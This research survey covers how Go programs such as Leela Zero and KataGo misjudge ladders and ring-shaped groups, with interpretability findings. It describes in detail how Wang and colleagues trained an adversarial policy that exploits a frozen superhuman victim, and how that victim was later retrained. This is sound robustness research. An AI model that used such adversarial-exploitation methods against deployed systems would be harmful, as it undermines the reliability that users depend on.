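Channel 118 seems to register a stone in a certain direction, whether or not that stone matters. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer had a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. The channel therefore does not detect ladders. Some other part of the network has to recognize the ladder and combine that with the channel's information about the stone, and Du did not locate that part.

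Most of the computation behind the channel's signal is also unexplained, even though this is the best-located signal in the network. Du traced it back to 154 combinations of layer and channel in the first four layers, involving 89 different channels. Together these reproduced an effect of only 31.5%, or about 40% of the effect of patching channel 118.

Du wanted to learn whether Leela Zero searches internally, and found a few channels whose activations looked as if they were playing out the ladder. Patching showed that these channels had no causal role in the decision. Because of this, and because the judgment forms so early, Du concluded that the network uses simple heuristics.

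The failed patching test is good evidence against those channels, and it shows the risk of inferring a mechanism from a suggestive picture. The early timing is weaker evidence, because four turns of a ladder move the pattern by only one diagonal step, and a single convolution can carry a signal that far. A network could therefore follow a ladder's path across the board in a few layers without representing every turn, much as the Sokoban network extends its routes square by square. In Leela Zero, however, channel 118 behaves the same when there is no ladder to follow, which is evidence against this kind of path-following.

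A shortcut along the diagonal can be sound, since people use one too. But Leela Zero's version works well only for some ladders. Du used just two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. Players rarely play ladders out in real games, so long ones are probably rare in training, which would explain the poor results on them. The correct rule is the same however many stones are already in the ladder, so a sound concept would not become much less accurate at other lengths. The 50 pairs also used only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone in the path.

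The main experiments covered ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Leela Zero performs about equally well on ladders in all four directions, but it uses separate mechanisms for them, since convolutions do not treat a rotated pattern as the same pattern. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked with Du, found a similar early breaker signal for each of the other three directions.

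Du found a clearer effect of orientation in how the network decides whether to pass, which means giving up a turn. The network stores most of the information about passing along the top edge of the board, but activations in the third row from the bottom also contribute. From this, Du predicted that one of four rotated versions of an artificial position would make passing more likely. The network did give passing two to three times as much probability in that version as in the others, although all four are equivalent under the rules. The ladder study produced no comparable prediction of an error from knowledge of the mechanism.

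KataGo's creator, David Wu, reached a similar conclusion from another weakness. In a comment under Du's post, he mentioned positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognize that a large group is about to lose its last liberty. He thinks such networks learn layers of heuristics that almost always work but can fail in rare cases where nothing has forced them to be right.

### Later tests with transformers

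No one appears to have published a replication of Du's experiments. The closest later work is *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), in which Ju, Wu and colleagues compared network designs. They trained two ten-layer Go networks on a million games by strong human amateurs. One was purely convolutional. In the other, three of the ten layers were transformer layers, which can pass information directly between distant points.

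The researchers collected about 1.66 million ladders from human games, half of which ended in escape. They froze each network and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether the stones would escape. On separate test positions, the probe was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one. To be counted as right, it had to give a score above 0.5 for an escape or below −0.5 for a capture. The 59.15% is therefore not directly comparable to the 50% that guessing would achieve, because a score between those thresholds counted as a mistake even when its sign was correct.

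Distance across the board cannot by itself explain the gap between the two networks. The convolutional network's ten layers, with two convolutions each, can carry a signal across the board, though few layers remain to use it once it arrives. The result fits the suspicion that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders, but it is weak evidence about self-play engines, because both networks learned from human games and the convolutional one has a quarter as many layers as Leela Zero. Even the mixed network's probe missed one ladder in five.

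The older findings are still the standard example. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) begins by citing ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as one of the known flaws of programs trained with AlphaZero's method.

### KataGo's hand-made answer

Wu used conventional code to work out ladders and give KataGo's network the results, rather than waiting for the network to learn ladders by itself. In the version Wu described in 2020, the input includes 18 maps of the board, four of which concern ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks the moves that catch enemy stones in a ladder.

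This input shows whether a capture works, so the network no longer has to work out the ladder's moves. This is true even during tree search, because the code runs again for every position the network evaluates. The network still has to compare the value of capturing a few stones with that of a move elsewhere, and detect when a new stone could both break a ladder and threaten something else.

Nobody has measured how much the ladder maps contribute by themselves. In a two-day test, Wu removed them together with the liberty counts, the other Go-specific inputs and two small rules for the end of the game. The network then took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

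KataGo's competence with ladders is therefore poor evidence about what its network has learned. In other programs, too, good overall play has hidden the fact that a concept was learned late, as in ELF OpenGo, or covers only some cases, as in Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues consider the ladder problem solved in KataGo, but they note that other programs still make ladder errors even with thousands of search steps per move. They add that the same remedy can't fix a flaw nobody knows about, or one whose correct rule is too hard to program.

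## How a weak program beats KataGo with ring-shaped groups

KataGo also had a flaw that nobody had programmed around, because nobody knew an opponent could reliably exploit it. Go players had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse their games, apparently without discovering this. Wang and colleagues found the flaw by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program plays at a beginner's level, yet wins nearly every game against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human.

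### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary is a program trained to exploit another program, called the victim. It can make only legal moves, but during training and play it can run the victim's network on any position and use the output. It cannot read the network's parameters. Anyone who runs a copy of KataGo, which is free to download, has the same access. The victim is frozen, so it does not learn from the games it loses.

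The adversary learns much as KataGo did, but it plays its training games against KataGo rather than against itself. It trains only on positions where it is the one to move, so that it learns to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The researchers also changed the tree search. An ordinary search uses one network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when a program plays itself. The adversary's search uses its own network only for its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it picks a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. It therefore explores what KataGo is likely to play, even when that is a mistake. Suppose only one reply refutes the adversary's plan, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 1%. An ordinary search that found the reply would concentrate on it and abandon the plan. The adversary's search tries it only about once in every hundred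 visits to that position, so the plan keeps its high value.

This prediction is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. A more exact version runs KataGo's own search at each of these points. That multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers used this version only for some tests.

The adversary starts with random parameters and would lose every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak KataGo network. They moved to a later network each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the latest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's visits in steps, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary uses 600 visits and a much smaller network, which needs about 2% as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

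### The passing exploit

The paper's first version, from 2022, reported a different exploit. The adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters a few weak stones there. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game.

Two human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. The games used a standard set of rules for computer Go, which removes stones only if no sequence of moves could save them. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo gets no points for most of its territory. Without search, it lost 247 of 250 such games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

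Some Go players dismissed this as a technicality. In the online discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, one critic argued that KataGo was playing as its human users would want. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained on the rules they used. The researchers had also turned off the settings that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents.

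KataGo's pass was therefore a real mistake, but it reveals little about KataGo's concepts of Go. KataGo correctly evaluated most of the scattered stones as easy to capture. Its error concerned a scoring rule that matters only if the game ends before it captures them. A small amount of search, 32 visits, is enough to stop the exploit from working.

The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. When they trained a new adversary against this version, the method seemed for a time as if it might fail. One of them recalled in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team considered cancelling the run but let it continue because some hardware was idle. A few days later, the adversary's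 win rate rose sharply.

### A ring in the upper left

The new adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a large ring of connected KataGo stones. In *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, explains a typical game in which the adversary plays White and KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move.

1. The adversary opens with poor moves. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
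2. At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. KataGo surrounds the small group. Its surrounding stones connect all the way round and form a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary uses the "dead" stones inside the ring to help trap it. Over more than a hundred moves, it also surrounds the ring from the outside. Pelrine suspects that KataGo leaves many of these moves unanswered because it is already so strong in that area.
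5. At move 189, the adversary closes the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.

The game lasted another 109 moves, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

For most of a game like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when the ring has long been impossible to save.

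In another game, KataGo's estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, and was back above 99% at move 254. It was below 1% again at move 266, at 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The swings came during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. A ko can make a group's fate hard to predict, but that uncertainty would justify a middling estimate rather than swings between near 0% and near 100%. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

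The adversary's record on smaller boards also points to the ring as the cause. It trained on every board size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it forms rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Strange play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. The researchers wrote simple programs that play random moves around the edge, fill the board in a spiral or mirror KataGo's moves, and none did well once KataGo had even 4 visits.

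Before the adversary learned to exploit rings, less than halfway through its training, it was beating KataGo's network without search by capturing large groups that were about to run out of liberties. Most of these groups were not rings. This method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. So KataGo without search sometimes misjudged the liberties of large groups in general, but the adversary needed rings to beat KataGo with search.

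### Win rates and cost

The victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time, from before its developer added ring positions to its training. These results are for the normal version, without the rule against passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
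| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits. At ten million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two results differ by only five games, so they do not reliably show that the extra search helped. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the larger search, because the researchers ran it in 1,024 parallel threads instead of 10 to finish in reasonable time, and more threads tend to make the engine weaker at a fixed number of visits.

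Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor widely used for AI at the time. That is 14% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo, and their estimate is a lower bound. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but many of them took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching deeply.

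So finding the exploit took a lot of compute, and 14% of a large compute budget could in principle have produced a program that was better at Go than KataGo. The adversary's results against people can rule this out, though its win rates alone can't.

### Stronger than KataGo, weaker than an amateur

On the Elo scale, winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. KataGo rates near 4500 with only 512 visits, so if the scale held here, the adversary would rate above 5100 and no person would have a realistic chance against it.

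The adversary lost to Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

As in rock-paper-scissors, the results form a circle, with the adversary beating KataGo, KataGo beating strong humans, and amateurs beating the adversary. A program that beat KataGo by being better at Go would also beat amateurs, so the adversary's wins must come from something particular to KataGo's play. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern from the start, and say they would hesitate to call a program an attack if it were merely stronger than its victim.

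The evidence that KataGo beats strong humans is partly indirect, though Shin Jin-seo's handicap match supports the claim for a later version. The adversary was at a disadvantage in its games against amateurs because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

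One of those versions was a very early and much weaker network. At one stage of training, the adversary was winning more often against later KataGo networks but less often against this one. Pelrine examined the games and concluded that the early network probably did not evaluate the danger any better. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Stronger players leave out such moves because they gain nothing if the group is safe. The later KataGo networks played more efficiently, so they were more likely to lose a group when they misjudged its safety.

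### How much search helps

More search helps KataGo in many of these positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then increased KataGo's visits in those positions. A winning move became its first choice in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

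In six positions from such games, there were only three moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. KataGo needed up to 50,000 visits to choose correctly in two of them, and more than a million in another. This is probably because, as with ladders, few visits reach the capture, and the network's mistaken ratings of the earlier positions dominate the average.

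The adversary also adapted to opponents that search more. The researchers sampled 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits and found an average of 8.4 moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. In 25 wins against KataGo with far less search, the average was 6.4. A longer gap means KataGo has to search further ahead to find the capture in time.

In the most extreme test, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, again at its last chance to win. Even with a billion visits for a single move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. At the speed quoted above, one such move would take more than four days on a home computer. These positions are harder than typical ones because they come from games KataGo had already lost, but they show that no practical amount of search can be relied on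 to fix the error.

The win rates probably make search look more effective than it is. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, the adversary had trapped the ring and reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let the ring escape. When the researchers had the adversary predict KataGo's replies with at least some search, it found the right move in all five, though one required 100,000 simulated visits. KataGo had therefore reached a losing position in at least 46 of the 50 games.

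Even when KataGo escapes, it may not have detected the danger. Pelrine studied ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In every game, a ring had formed, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out before the adversary had a clear chance, usually with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to finish the game.

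### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won some games against Go programs it had never played before. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Both programs are probably superhuman at these settings, since they usually beat KataGo when it has 128 visits. A novice would normally win no games against them, so even a few wins are evidence of a shared weakness.

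The other programs may evaluate rings no better than KataGo does, despite these low percentages. The adversary still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, so it was often wrong. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player argued that all current neural-network programs misjudge the same final positions. The player thought the adversary had memorized sequences that work against one victim. Even after reaching a won position, it often makes several blunders that KataGo happens not to punish. Another program may choose different moves and save its group by accident.

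Human players who use the exploit usually close off such escapes, so their games better test whether the weakness is shared. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. Professionals are stronger, and even they normally lose to these programs.

According to *Human games*, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The KataGo network he played against was newer than the one the adversary trained against and should be at least as strong. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere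 to win.

Other players have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. *Vision transformer* also lists Golaxy. The exploit therefore does not depend on one exact sequence of moves or one set of network parameters. People can learn it as a general plan. They let the program surround a group, then surround the resulting ring themselves and make sure of the capture before the program defends. They must also keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

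Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. With nine stones, the program surrounded his inner group from the beginning, which made the ring slightly harder to set up. His own encirclement had many gaps, and the program could easily have saved its stones by making two eyes or capturing some of his. It did neither, and resigned after losing the ring. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would be virtually certain to beat any opponent.

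## Why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups

The adversary's games show that KataGo treats large rings as safe long after they are lost, but game records can't show how the network reaches that judgement. In early 2023, David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed that the network counts a group's liberties by a method that works for almost every shape but fails when the group closes on itself. There is now good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but nobody has confirmed that the network counts the way Wu suggests. An experiment with a different kind of network also shows that convolutions cannot fully explain the error.

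### Passing counts from stone to stone

To count a group's liberties, a network must combine information from all the group's stones. Convolutions move this information one short step per layer, which Wu compares to the game of telephone, where players whisper a message along a line.

Under this restriction, a simple way to count liberties is to pass running totals along the group in every direction. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes four to its western neighbour. Totals from the west travel east in the same way. Adding a stone's own liberties to the totals arriving from all sides then gives the count for the whole group. The total sent to a neighbour must exclude whatever came from that neighbour, or two adjacent stones would pass the same liberties back and forth forever.

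This method is correct for any group that branches without forming a loop, because only one path connects any two stones and information about each liberty reaches each stone once. In a ring, that information reaches each stone from both directions, then keeps circulating and arrives again.

A small model illustrates the problem, although it is not a description of KataGo's actual computation. Every stone has one liberty that it shares with no other stone, and all messages start at zero. At each step, every stone sends each of its neighbours

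own liberties + messages that arrived from its other neighbours one step earlier

A stone's count is its own liberty plus the latest messages sent to it. In a straight line of eight stones, a stone with *a* stones on one side and *b* on the other has a count of 1 + min(*t*, *a*) + min(*t*, *b*) after *t* steps. Every stone in the line reaches the correct total of 8 by step 7 and stays there. In a ring of eight, the messages keep growing, and every stone's count is 1 + 2*t* after *t* steps.

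| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of eight, fourth stone | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Line of eight, end stone | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Ring of eight, any stone | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 41 |

For the first three steps, the ring gives the same counts as the middle of the line. At step 4, the count rises to 9 because the liberty on the far side of the ring is counted twice, once from each direction. From step 8, a stone's own liberty is also counted again. After 20 steps, the count is 41, although the group has only eight liberties.

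The model takes more steps to miscount the liberties of a larger ring. In a ring of 30 stones, it first counts too many at step 15. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, which is more than enough for this error to occur.

The model repeats one rule at every step, whereas each layer of a real network has its own weights, and the network has to learn each step separately. A network could in principle count correctly by labelling each total with the part of the group it covers. Wu argues that this would use more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and almost never change the result of a game.

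He expects KataGo to judge small rings correctly, such as the eight stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are extremely common in training. The error should therefore appear only in rings too large for a few layers to cover.

### Liberties or eyes

A problem with the simplest version of this explanation is that KataGo's input already marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. Wang and colleagues describe these marks as a remedy for an older weakness, in which Go programs occasionally missed that a very large group was about to be captured. Yet KataGo often predicts a win until one move before it loses the ring. On KataGo's previous turn, the ring would normally have had only two or three liberties, so the input would have marked its stones.

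Wu points out that strong players care less about the literal number of liberties than about what he calls "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. For example, if a group has two liberties, but one is an eye and the opponent cannot safely fill the other without first making a connecting move, the capture takes three moves. KataGo's input gives only the literal count, so the network must estimate fighting liberties itself.

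Wu also reports that the networks he tried seem to misjudge a ring's eyes in the same way as its liberties, and he recommends that researchers study eyes first. A network only has to count two eyes to classify a group as alive. If part of an eye were counted again on each pass round the ring, the total would soon exceed two. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them, but a surrounded group with many liberties and no eyes will die if all its neighbours have two eyes.

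Miscounted eyes would also better explain why KataGo detects the danger so late. A group with exactly two liberties is safe if both are eyes, so an input that marks two liberties would not correct a network that had counted one eye twice. This support is indirect because no one has measured how many eyes KataGo's network assigns to a ring.

### Breaking the ring

One reader doubted that counting could fully explain the misjudgments, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which one group surrounds another and the two share liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, because if KataGo solves those problems and fails only when the surrounding group forms a large ring, the ring must be causing the failures.

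Wu had also edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged so that the stones surrounding the inner group no longer connected all the way round. He could break the ring with a crosscut, a square of four stones in which each player holds two opposite corners and neither pair is connected. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a closed ring and correctly judged those with a broken one. This held whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group. Wu described these tests informally and did not say how many positions he tried.

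Wang and colleagues published pairs of positions that show the same thing more precisely. In one pair, which they built by hand, swapping the colours of two stones completes or breaks the ring but does not change the score, the best moves, the liberty counts or which groups live or die. In another pair, taken from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, changing the colour of one stone alters the score by at most a point. Without tree search, many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently.

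These pairs are strong evidence that the closed ring causes the misjudgement, because little else changes within each pair. They are weaker evidence for Wu's account of the counting, since any mistake specific to rings would produce the same result.

It is also unclear exactly which groups the network treats as rings. In some games KataGo misjudged a ring that still lacked a stone, and Wang and colleagues think the network probably still treats such a group as a ring. This would fit Wu's account if the network passed totals between stones that the opponent can't easily separate, as well as between stones that touch. Go players also consider such stones connected, but no one has tested exactly which stones the network treats as connected.

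Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero for Go, also badly misjudged rings when Wu entered test positions into them by hand. So the error does not come from an accident in one training run. But all four programs were convolutional and had learned by playing themselves, and either shared feature could be responsible.

### Divergence at layer 26

Wang and colleagues then looked for the error inside the network by running nine successive versions of KataGo on the same ring position and comparing their activations layer by layer. The two most recent had been trained on some ring positions that Wu had added to correct the flaw. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version began to differ, slightly at first and more clearly from layers 16 and 21. When the activations were averaged over whole channels, the two retrained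 versions differed from the others after layer 21. Retraining on rings therefore seems to have changed the later layers much more than the early ones.

The researchers also compared one network's activations on a ring and its broken counterpart. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly over the entire board. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with the most recent retrained one on the ring position, so retraining changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

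The researchers used two more pairs of positions as checks. In the first pair, the group was alive whether or not the ring was closed, and the same channels differed again, but less strongly. In the second, the ring was broken on both boards and the researchers moved an unrelated stone. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they do not react to just any small change.

These channels may, however, be reacting to the result of the error. Whether a large ring survives usually decides the game. A network that evaluates the ring as safe on one board and dead on the other will also predict different winners, so a channel that carried the expected winner could easily differ over the whole board. Such a channel would differ less when the group is alive on both boards. Its sign would also depend on whose turn it is, as the researchers found in these channels.

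Separating the two possibilities would require a pair of positions in which one stone decides the fate of a large group that is not a ring. If the same channels changed as much there, they would probably be carrying the expected result rather than the cause of the misjudgement.

Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may not be the root cause, because other differences appear in earlier layers. Their method also only compares activations, so it does not show that KataGo's evaluation of the ring depends on these channels. Researchers could test that by patching their activations from the broken-ring board into the network's run on the closed ring, much as Du did with Leela Zero's ladder channel.

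No one has traced a circuit that counts liberties or eyes in any of these networks. Du mentioned in 2023 that a group in a Redwood Research programme had studied a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced the error to a mechanism either. Wu's hypothesis still rests on how the networks behave and on what convolutions make easy to learn. He was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right, but said the details might be wrong.

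### A transformer with the same weakness

If KataGo misjudges rings because its network passes information only between neighbouring points, a network without that restriction should judge them better. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports an experiment in which researchers kept KataGo's inputs and output layers but replaced the convolutional layers between them with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. A vision transformer divides its input into patches. In every layer, each patch can take information from every other patch, so information can cross the board in a single layer. Each patch covers two by two points, which gives 100 patches for a full-size board with a small margin.

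The researchers trained the new network through self-play, without any games from convolutional networks. They expanded it from 4 layers to 8 and then 16, and the training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 GPU. *Vision transformer* reports an estimated rating of 3877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, the network beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang. It lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after falling behind in a complicated opening sequence that earlier programs had also misplayed. Unlike KataGo, the transformer had not trained on hand-made positions to correct this weakness. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the rematch, which the transformer won.

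The transformer also misjudged rings. The adversary trained against KataGo plays at a beginner's level and had not played the transformer before, but it won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings. These rings usually had a small group inside, and the board had very little open space. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by capturing a ring.

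The adversary's extra training took 409 V100-days, about 73% of what the transformer's training had needed. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that transformers can be exploited with little computation, but it is much better evidence about the cause of the misjudgement, because a stronger all-round player would not have needed rings to win.

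The adversary beat the 16-layer transformer even on 13-by-13 boards. A smaller board should have helped if the transformer had too few layers to judge a ring that covers much of a full-size board. The researchers also built an 11-by-11 ring position by hand that the transformer misjudged even with 512 visits. They conclude that a slightly deeper transformer would probably not do much better, though they do not rule out that a much deeper one would.

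A small convolutional network, trained with the same settings for comparison, became about as strong as the 8-layer transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer was also very successful against this network, so its method did not depend on anything specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and their vulnerability tended to grow as they became stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

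### What remains of the explanation

The experiment shows that convolution isn't necessary for the error. It doesn't show that KataGo's convolutions don't contribute to its error, or that Wu is wrong about double counting. A transformer can also learn to pass totals between neighbouring parts of the board, and it would then misjudge rings for the same reason. It may instead make a different mistake that leads to the same losses, such as treating any large group in an area it dominates as safe.

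In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post announcing the results, the writer Gwern Branwen said that he had apparently been wrong to suspect convolutions. But he thought the attack on the transformer looked different, so convolutions might still partly explain the original attack. Wu advised against reading much into the difference. Fights around rings vary in the size of the ring, the size of any eye it has, the state of the group inside and the number of liberties on each side. An adversary faces little pressure to keep exploring once it finds a variation that works, so which one it finds is partly chance.

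Work by Ju and colleagues suggests that architecture affects how badly a network misjudges rings. They tested the convolutional network from their ladder study and the mixed one, which includes transformer layers, on predicting who would own the ring in 24 games that the adversary had played against KataGo. On a scale from −1 (White) to 1 (Black), the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one.

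A network that always chose the wrong owner with full confidence would have an error of 4, and one that always answered 0, meaning undecided, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network therefore tended to assign the rings to the wrong player. The mixed network did much better, but on average it did no better than a network that always answered 0.

Each network played 30 games from each of the 24 ring positions. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed network. Ju and colleagues also map what some of the mixed network's attention heads focus on. In a game with a ring, one head focuses on white stones all over the board that survive to the end. This suggests that the network represents which groups live, but the researchers did not disable the head to test whether the network's judgement of the ring depends on it.

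Both of these networks learned from the games of strong human amateurs rather than from self-play, which *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names as a likely remaining cause once convolution is excluded. A program that only plays equally strong opponents that judge positions the same way may stop exploring. If neither side can tell that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, and the training games will not correct the error. But the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games misjudged rings too, so self-play, like convolution, seems not to be necessary for the error. The network was much weaker than KataGo and may have lost some games for other reasons, but its wrong ownership predictions were specifically about the rings.

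Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play games. Wu estimates that rings not already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. He says a notable case comes up in professional tournaments only every few years and usually makes the news.

If only one game in 10,000 had a vulnerable ring, KataGo's 57 million training games would still have included 5,700 examples. People can learn from far fewer. But training does little to correct a method that fails so rarely, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles.

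The first retraining results support this. Wu added ring positions to a small share of KataGo's self-play games, and within two months the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically, so it could evidently learn more about rings than ordinary games had taught it.

Wu gave rarity more weight after the transformer result. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, he wrote that rings are too rare in self-play for networks to learn them well, and that too little carries over from ordinary fights between large groups. Self-play contains many capturing races, and liberties are counted the same way in a ring as anywhere else, so a network that had learned to count each liberty exactly once would need no special practice with rings. Rarity can explain why training did not correct the error, but not which faulty method the network learned.

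Researchers could test Wu's explanation by training a probe to read the number of liberties or eyes from a network's activations, using only groups that do not form rings, and then applying it to rings. If Wu is right, the probe's totals for rings should be too high and should rise from layer to layer, as they do in the simple model. Removing the surplus from the activations should then make the network less confident that the ring is safe. The same experiment on the transformer would show whether it makes KataGo's mistake or a different one.

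## Whether retraining repaired the flaw

When David Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, he also created a test of whether a network learns a general rule from examples or only a list of cases. A network that has learned a general rule about rings should also judge unfamiliar ones correctly, while one that has learned only a list should keep failing on rings the list doesn't cover. Games against the original adversary can't be used to distinguish them, because either kind of network could learn to beat it. A newly trained adversary is a better test, because its training rewards it for finding rings that the network still misjudges.

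### Ring positions in self-play

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added them, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. Two months after this training began, Wu wrote that the predictions were still improving with each new network, but that some kinds of ring fight seemed harder to learn than others.

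KataGo's May 2023 network had five months of this training. *Early adversarial training* reports that the network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without tree search. The June 2022 network had lost every game to the same adversary without search, so the improvement was in the network itself.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against the May 2023 network. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when KataGo used 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. A general rule about rings should work in both places, although the surrounding stones also changed.

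### New adversaries against newer networks

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also reports attacks on two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Both new ring attacks started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network.

| KataGo network | Time training on rings | New training for the adversary (V100-days) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
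|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network. This cut that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. The researchers then needed only 293 V100-days to train a new adversary that won 75% of its games, and they stopped training it while it was still improving.

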